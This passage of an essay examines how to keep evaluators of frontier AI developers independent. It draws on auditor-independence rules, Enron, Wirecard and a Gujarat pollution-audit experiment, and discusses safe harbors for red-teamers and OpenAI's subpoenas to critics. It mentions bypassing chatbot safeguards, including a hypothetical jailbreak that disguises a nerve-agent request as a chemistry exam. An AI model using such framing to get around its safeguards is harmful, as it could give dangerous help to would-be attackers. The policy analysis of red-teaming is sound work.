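EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* is one source for METR's terms at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Several researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

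Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that their access is not what Altman pledged. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, and also questions Goodfire's role, which looks like contract work for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing so much money is a sign of independence, but the possibility of a sale is still an inducement that a non-profit evaluator would not face.

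By early December the first dispute had become public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could complain openly because it had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the project.

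### Working inside the company, under its rules

Employee-like access would weaken the first two levers. An evaluator who works in the building every day does not need a new invitation after each incident, and she can follow a problem beyond the dates a company would have chosen. She also learns which data to request. The investigators in July had to request data about systems they had never used, and a colleague working beside them could have told them which records were missing.

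OpenAI's rules for Apollo remove part of this advantage. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can reasonably want to know who discusses its secrets, but an employee who believes her manager is hiding a failed test would probably stay away if the company had to learn that she wanted to talk. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to remain unnoticed.

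A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an approved engineer might tell Apollo that her team had switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, it could publish. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and the request itself might reveal who had talked. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn about the monitor.

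The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misunderstand what they saw. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the company may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But it may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a finding, and the finding is easier to dismiss without that evidence.

A company can also discipline embedded evaluators. They work on its premises, follow its security rules and, at Anthropic, use its equipment. A company can normally see which files people open on its laptops. If a METR employee sent a worrying result to a colleague outside the approved team, the company could treat it as a breach and cancel her access. That might be justified, because the result could contain secrets. But the rules might also be unclear, as Tomek Korbak says they were when OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR.

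An evaluator in that position would have less legal protection than an employee, because California's SB 53 would not cover her. She would probably keep her job and salary, so her loss would be smaller than Korbak's. METR could lose much more, because if the company ended the whole arrangement over one person's mistake, METR would lose its access to the models and the public would lose the reports.

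Each company has only a few small teams of evaluators, so when a critical evaluator loses access for breaking a rule, outsiders will rarely find a more favourable one who broke the same rule. Without that comparison, they will struggle to tell discipline from retaliation. Access agreements could help by requiring developers to give written reasons before cancelling anyone's access, letting the evaluator appoint a replacement, and allowing it to publish the fact that access had ended. OpenAI's rules include a dispute procedure and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods usually delay a move from checking a company to working for it, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer.

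Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises voluntarily, so an evaluator whose findings became too damaging to the company would still depend on the company choosing to keep them.

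## How financial auditors are kept independent of the companies they audit

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who check their accounts, but the law limits how they can use that power. The limits protect auditor independence, which means freedom from financial, personal and career ties that could bias an auditor's judgement. Many of the American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

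### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also consulted for it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million. According to a U.S. Senate report of July 2002, about $27 million of this was for consulting, which leaves about $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, work that a company's own staff normally do.

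Arthur Andersen audited Enron deals that it had helped to design. Enron used specially created companies, called the Raptors, to keep investment losses out of its accounts. On paper the Raptors insured Enron against the losses, but their main asset was a claim on Enron's own stock, so Enron was really insuring itself. Andersen earned about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors, so an auditor who rejected them would have been rejecting work that the firm had already sold.

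Some people at Andersen had doubts. At a meeting in February 2001, they discussed Enron's practices, estimated that Andersen's fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and concluded that the firm could manage the risks (Fox News, 2015). The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

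Enron's directors told the Senate's investigators that Andersen never shared its concerns with them, although they had given it chances to speak without managers present. But none of the audit committee members the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

In October 2001 Andersen decided that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and Enron had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen went out of business too, and 28,000 people lost their jobs as a result, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

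Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. The firm could have afforded to lose Enron as a client, but the partners who ran the account had far more at stake. A rule based only on the firm's total income would not have addressed the pressure on those partners.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Sarbanes-Oxley bans an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company it audits. The banned services include bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, management work and the design of financial computer systems. The ban keeps auditors from checking their own firm's work and removes consulting fees that a client could threaten to withdraw. Tax advice is generally allowed if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

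The audit committee, a group of directors, must also hire, pay and oversee the auditor, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss an auditor who questions their figures. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. At Enron, committee member Lord Wakeham received $6,000 a month for consulting, which the act would now forbid. Wakeham was the director who told investigators he had worried that Andersen was too close to management, so consulting fees do not always stop a director from seeing a problem.

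The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years, though the accounting firm can stay indefinitely. Rotation limits how far one person's career can depend on one client, and a partner who expects a successor to read the files has more reason to be careful.

The act also has a waiting period, similar to the cool-off periods in OpenAI's rules for evaluators. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive, finance chief or another senior finance official within about a year, the accounting firm can no longer audit that company. This gives the company a reason to wait before offering the job. The rule does not stop an auditor from going easy on a client in the hope of a job two years later.

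Section 303 of the act deals with direct pressure. It forbids directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. SEC Rule 13b2-2, which puts the section into effect, applies if the person knew or should have known that the pressure could have that result. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it gave examples of conduct that could break it:

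- offering the auditor a bribe, a future job or a consulting contract
- threatening to cancel the firm's work if it objects to the company's accounting
- trying to have a partner removed from the audit because the partner objects to the accounting
- giving the auditor a misleading legal analysis
- blackmail or physical threats

Enron's request to remove Bass resembles the third example. Under today's rule, the SEC would still have to show that the request could have led to misleading accounts and that the person who made it should have known this. Only the SEC can bring a civil case to enforce section 303, so the auditor cannot sue under it.

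A separate SEC rule, older than Sarbanes-Oxley, makes it harder to replace an auditor quietly. If a public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days and describe any serious disagreement the two had over the accounts or the audit in the previous two financial years, even if they settled it. The company must then publish a letter from the former auditor stating whether it agrees with that description. A company can still switch to a friendlier auditor, but investors will learn of the disagreement.

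### An experiment with who pays the auditor

Under all of these rules, the client still pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

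The system already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

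The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
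4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated this difference for each pollutant:

d = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose an auditor reports 140 units, the repeat reading is 200 and s is 100. Then d is −0.6, so the auditor reported too little pollution. The researchers averaged the differences for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages.

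Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

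About six months after the last audit visits, the plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They consider the high readings genuine because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

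The plants received all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some readings were repeated. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

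The regulator's willingness to punish also mattered. In the year before the experiment, it had water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of the plants. If the regulator had ignored honest reports, plants would have had much less reason to clean up.

### Rotation costs and the collapse of Wirecard

Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change their accounting firm regularly, not just the partner in charge, but Congress did not require this in Sarbanes-Oxley. The European Union later adopted such a rule for listed companies, banks and insurers. The limit is normally ten years, but member states can extend it.

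A new firm has less reason to defend old decisions, but it must learn the business and may miss problems that an auditor who knows the company would notice. Large companies also have few firms to choose from. In 2017 four accounting firms, known as the Big Four, audited every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If a company must leave one of them and two others sell it consulting services that its auditor may not provide, only the fourth can take over without delay.

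Wirecard, a German payments company, passed its audits for about ten years. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposedly in bank accounts in Asia. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. The Financial Times reported that in earlier years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of checking directly with a bank in Singapore. Independence rules give an auditor fewer reasons to overlook a problem, but they cannot ensure that it checks the evidence properly.

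Outsiders had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years, and some of them faced criminal investigation as a result. The Financial Times began publishing doubts about them in 2015. In 2019 BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists after Wirecard collapsed.

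Matthew Earl, a short seller who had published allegations against Wirecard, said that people watched his home and that he received many emails designed to steal his passwords. Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore who became a source for the Financial Times, said the company had forced him out.

BaFin had some reason to suspect market manipulation, since short sellers gain from bad news whether or not it is true. But its actions made Wirecard look like the victim and discouraged other critics from speaking out. A rule like 13b2-2 protects only the auditor, so it would not have helped Earl, Gill or the journalists, who found the problem first but had no official role in checking Wirecard.

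### The American audit regulator in 2026

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a non-profit corporation that sets standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers fund it through fees, so no audit firm can cut off its income.

The PCAOB is still operating, but the government has changed its leaders and reduced its budget. The SEC appoints the board, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*. Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026 (PCAOB (2026)). He had spent 40 years at EY, one of the firms the board oversees, before retiring in 2019. That career gives him useful knowledge of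 how audits work, but it is also the kind of tie that independence rules try to limit.

The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the SEC cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000. Atkins presented the cuts as fiscal discipline (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*). The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

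The board is still doing enforcement work, and in November it set up five specialist units in its enforcement division, including one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It is too early to tell whether the changes will weaken audits, but they show how quickly a government can alter an independent regulator's priorities if it controls the appointments and the budget.

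### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Two recent papers adapt these ideas to AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with weak rules could pass easily.

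A developer could also pass a review if its rules are vague. Homewood and colleagues cite a line in Anthropic's 2025 framework stating that the company "may" ask outside experts for input before certain decisions. No reviewer could find a breach of that line, because it doesn't require the company to ask. A developer could fix this by stating when it must consult experts.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer and find that none has all the necessary skills. The Big Four have long experience doing compliance work and handling confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology but had no experience with compliance reviews when the paper appeared. The two kinds of firm could work together, though a developer might then struggle to tell which was responsible for a mistake. A reviewer that also sells model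 evaluations to the developer has a conflict of interest similar to Andersen's.

An auditor's independence is of limited use if employees are afraid to mention a failed test. They may hide problems from a reviewer for much the same reasons that deter whistleblowers, so Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and protection from retaliation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of AI auditors with its own licences and regulator. Auditors would have access to confidential information and check a developer's whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models. An accreditation programme would certify them at several levels, with specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect their work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To prevent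 one government or industry from controlling this body, several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain clients if governments required audits. But many of the proposals would restrict such organisations. Lead auditors could not own direct equity in the developer they audit, and audit firms would have to disclose their financial ties and avoid depending heavily on one client.

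The table applies the financial rules and the Gujarat reforms to AI evaluation.

| Rule | What it would require for AI | Who would have to act | What does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consulting for audit clients | An evaluator could not also sell the developer safety advice or help to train its models | Evaluators, then lawmakers | So few people have the skills that a ban could leave some work undone |
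| Independent directors hire the auditor | Directors without ties to management would choose the evaluator and receive its full report | Developers' boards | Managers would still control much of the access to models and data |
| The lead partner changes every five years | A new person would lead the evaluation, probably after less than five years because models change quickly | Evaluators | A small evaluator may have nobody else qualified to lead |
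| Waiting period before joining a client | People would wait before moving between a developer and its evaluator, in either direction | Developers and evaluators, through contracts | A long wait could exclude many of the available experts |
| No coercing or misleading the auditor | Developers could not threaten an evaluator's access or deceive it to obtain a better report | Congress or state legislatures | Few laws require safety statements as detailed as company accounts |
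| Public notice when an auditor leaves | The developer would explain the departure, and the evaluator could publish a reply | Developers, through contracts, or lawmakers | An explanation might reveal a security flaw |
| Random assignment and a central pool | A public body would choose evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers | Governments | Evaluators specialise, so a random choice might pick one without the right skills |
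| Repeat readings | A second evaluator would repeat some of the tests with the same access | Developers and a regulator | Two honest evaluators may get different results |
| A regulator for auditors | A public or non-profit body would license and inspect evaluators | Congress, or several governments together | It would have no agreed standards to enforce |

### Scarce experts, few clients and missing standards

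In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. Many other experts hold equity in AI companies, and former employees of private companies often cannot sell it quickly. The proposed compromise would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks, with their ties disclosed, while someone without direct equity leads the audit. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the leader would still depend on the recent employees to understand the results.

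Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are hard to apply in AI because there are few developers. Some professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. It could add smaller AI companies or other kinds of work, but if it audited only the leading frontier developers, it would probably exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

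Auditors would no longer depend financially on the companies they audit if they were paid by insurers, through a levy or from a pool run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular method because there is limited evidence on how well each works, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Changing who pays would do little for METR, which depends on developers more for access than for money. A Gujarat plant had to accept the auditor it was assigned, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse an evaluator. A central pool would not change that unless a law required developers to give evaluators access.

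The lack of standards is an even larger obstacle to copying the experiment. The Gujarat researchers could compare two measurements of the same pollutant, taken with the same method. An evaluator who asks whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon must choose the tasks, the testers and how much help the testers receive. If one evaluator reports that a model completed 30% of its tasks and another reports 50%, the first might have favoured the developer or used harder tasks. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing could encourage them to copy each other's methods.

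Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing their questions and measures of success before they start, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. A regulator could then ask another evaluator to follow the same plan with the same access. Developers change their models often, so the second evaluator would need the exact version the first one tested.

Random assignment could start in specialities that have several qualified evaluators. For example, a regulator could choose at random among cybersecurity evaluators for a test of hacking ability, even if only one organisation was qualified to test for biological risks. This would stop the developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator for at least some tests.

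The rules on coercion and departures need fewer experts and no agreed method of testing. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a law modelled on section 303 could also forbid developers to threaten or deceive an evaluator to support such a statement. Letting evaluators sue would correct a weakness in section 303, though developers would object that an evaluator could then turn an ordinary dispute over access into a lawsuit.

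Developers could promise, without waiting for a law, to announce an evaluator's departure within four business days and describe any unresolved disagreement. The evaluator could publish a short reply, and both could leave out confidential details. A developer could still replace a critical evaluator, but it would have to disclose the change.

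## A safe harbor for outside testers, and subpoenas to critics

METR negotiated an agreement with OpenAI before its investigators read any records. Most independent red-teamers have no such agreement and are bound by terms of service that usually forbid the tests they want to run. A safe harbor would protect them through an advance promise, made by law or by a company, not to punish good-faith research that follows stated rules.

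### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, perhaps disguising the request in 50 different ways. Each attempt looks to the company like the misuse its terms prohibit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common research methods such as bypassing a model's safeguards. The terms let developers sue researchers, or close their accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

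Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but they did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning and gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

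The threat of suspension also affects what people choose to study. Some researchers test milder failures than the ones that worry them, or share their findings only with friends. Many prefer models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, because they can run them on their own computers without an account. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers also feared losing the chance to work at these companies.

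This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone too worried to start research, so it cannot show how much the terms prevent. At an October workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that real examples of deterred research would help persuade lawmakers to act.

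### Computer-misuse and anti-circumvention law

A tester in the United States could also face claims under federal laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Companies can sue under the act, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person does not violate the CFAA merely by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. This gives a good defence to a tester who types prohibited questions into her own account. Her defence is weaker if she opens a new account after a ban, because the company has told her to stay out.

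Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear when defeating a chatbot's safeguards would violate it. Longpre and colleagues note that companies have used both laws against security researchers. They also cite OpenAI's response to The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which the company accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to obtain evidence.

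In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not stop companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges. It also may not cover much AI research, since a chatbot's racist advice is a serious flaw but not necessarily a security flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting security flaws, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

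The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 of the DMCA every three years, and one already covers security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused it on the Copyright Office's advice. The office agreed that the research was important but found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms and control of their platforms, rather than section 1201. The decision suggests that the DMCA is a smaller threat to most testers than it had seemed, but the office has no power over account suspensions, which are a larger threat.

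### The two promises proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, along with an open letter urging AI companies to adopt it. They asked for two voluntary promises.

Under the **legal promise**, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claim and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. Software companies already make such promises for security research. GitHub, which hosts code, treats research that follows its policy as authorized under both laws.

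Under the **technical promise**, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. It would also offer:

- a research access programme with independent and timely review of applications
- a transparent appeal for anyone whose account it restricted
- reinstatement if the appeal showed that the research was in good faith

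In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covered, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If a test exposed someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this themselves. Researchers therefore had to trust the judgement of a company that their findings might embarrass. Longpre and colleagues wanted courts or independent reviewers to be able to decide instead.

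Longpre and colleagues also suggested that universities, non-profits or government bodies could vet researchers before they start. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, authorise its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The main weakness is that a company could choose only friendly organisations as partners. To reduce this risk, they proposed that the National AI Research Resource, an American government programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, should help choose the partners.

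The case for the promises rested partly on a comparison of seven developers' policies in early 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. None of the seven gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any evidence of an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules.

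### What companies have adopted since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It remained unclear which activities this covered, or whether testers without a university post could rely on it. Cohere, another developer, allowed adversarial tests but made no explicit legal promise.

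Other policies stayed close to traditional security research. IBM's safe harbor (2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating a security flaw. CyberScoop describes similar limits in Anthropic's disclosure policy, under which the company expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers, but it selects the members and commissions their work.

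In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and a larger group of researchers, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that passes reports to every developer affected. Software companies have long had such systems. The centre would be especially useful when several models share a weakness, because a tester who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Ellis's *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting* also recommends coordinated disclosure, drawing on lessons from software security.

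An industry standard followed on 20 January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support researchers if others bring claims over authorized work. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, adds that the adopting company may not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practice, but the guide names no one to settle the dispute.

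The standard comes close to the 2024 legal promise but covers little of the technical one, since neither the announcement nor the guide mentions account suspensions. It is optional and applies only to a company's own systems. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but does not name any AI developer that had adopted the standard.

### A tester who reports a failure and loses her account

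Suppose an independent tester finds on 1 March that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if she presents the request as a chemistry exam. She tells the company that day. On 3 March an automatic filter suspends her account because of the conversations she reported. In the table, the company is assumed to have made both of the promises proposed in 2024.

| What happens next | Legal promise | Technical promise |
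|---|---|---|
| The company threatens to sue her for breaking its terms | Protects her if she followed the disclosure policy | No effect |
| The account stays closed | No effect | She can appeal, and the company must reopen it if she acted in good faith |
| She loses two months of work while she waits | No effect | No compensation |
| A prosecutor investigates her | The company's authorization helps her defence but does not bind the prosecutor | No effect |
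| She tries the same request on a competitor's chatbot | No effect, unless the competitor has made its own promise | The same |
| She publishes the exact wording on 4 March | She probably loses protection | She probably loses protection |
| The company ignores her report | It does not have to fix the flaw | The same |

The suspension itself might not break the technical promise, which requires only reasonable efforts. A filter cannot easily distinguish a tester from a poisoner, so her protection depends on a quick appeal to somebody who can compare the flagged conversations with her report. The company would break the promise if it refused to reopen her account because her findings were embarrassing.

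If the company did nothing about the flaw, she could normally publish from 30 May, after the usual 90 days. She could tell the public that the safeguard had failed without giving the wording that defeated it, and she would need to leave out the recipe. HackerOne's standard would protect her from a lawsuit by the company, but she would have to argue that the exemption from the company's terms also entitled her to her account.

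Neither promise would protect a test that is itself a crime. Longpre and colleagues note that some places ban producing certain images, even to test a model's safeguards, and a company cannot waive criminal law. They recommend that governments give clear guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, provide their own safe harbor.

### People who would falsely claim to be researchers

One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim it too. Someone who actually wanted a nerve agent could claim to be doing research, and a company that had promised leniency might leave their account open.

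Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what a person did, which courts or reviewers can judge afterwards. A poisoner who never reported the flaw would have no claim. This reply works well for the legal promise, because a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to deter somebody planning a murder, and the company loses little by giving up such lawsuits. It is less convincing for the technical promise, because a finding of bad faith would come after the chatbot had already given out the recipe. The company should therefore be free to suspend an account at once and review it afterwards.

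Registering researchers in advance would make the reviews much easier. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company suspends 10,000 accounts a month, of which 50 belong to real researchers. If all 50 appeal and 5% of the other users falsely claim to be researchers, the company receives about 550 appeals, of which one in 11 is genuine. If the 50 have registered through a university, the company can check the name on each appeal against a list.

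But registration would exclude some of the people a safe harbor is meant to help. An amateur with no university connection may find a failure by accident, and a researcher who fears for her career may not want to tell a developer that she is testing its models. A fair system would let registered researchers keep working while reviewers examined a flagged conversation, and let everyone else appeal after a suspension. It could limit the most dangerous tests, such as those involving weapons, to people an outside organisation had vetted.

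Independent reviewers would also need to see the evidence. If a company gave them only its own summary of the conversations, the company would still largely decide what counted as good faith.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A safe harbor for testers would not help people who criticise a company's plans or lobby for laws the company opposes. In 2025 OpenAI demanded documents from several such critics for its court case with Elon Musk. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, had sued to stop it from turning into an ordinary for-profit business. He said this change betrayed its charitable purpose.

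OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. In American federal cases a lawyer can issue one to somebody outside the lawsuit without asking a judge first. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that at least seven non-profits received them:

- Encode, which had worked on California's SB 53
- The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and co-published a critical report called The OpenAI Files
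- the San Francisco Foundation
- the campaign group Ekō
- the Future of Life Institute
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI also served subpoenas on some of their staff personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at dinnertime. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, was away when a man knocked on his door in Oklahoma, and later received his subpoena by email. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also received one.

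In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded or worked with the group, but it also demanded much more. It wanted The Midas Project to name all its donors, with the dates and amounts of their gifts, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance. It demanded Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived in August. The subpoena to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly covered two other California bills.

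Some of these documents could have exposed confidential sources. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so full compliance would have revealed to the company which of them had talked. A former employee considering speaking to a non-profit must now allow for the possibility that her old company might obtain the notes, even if the non-profit intends to keep her name secret.

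### OpenAI's reasons

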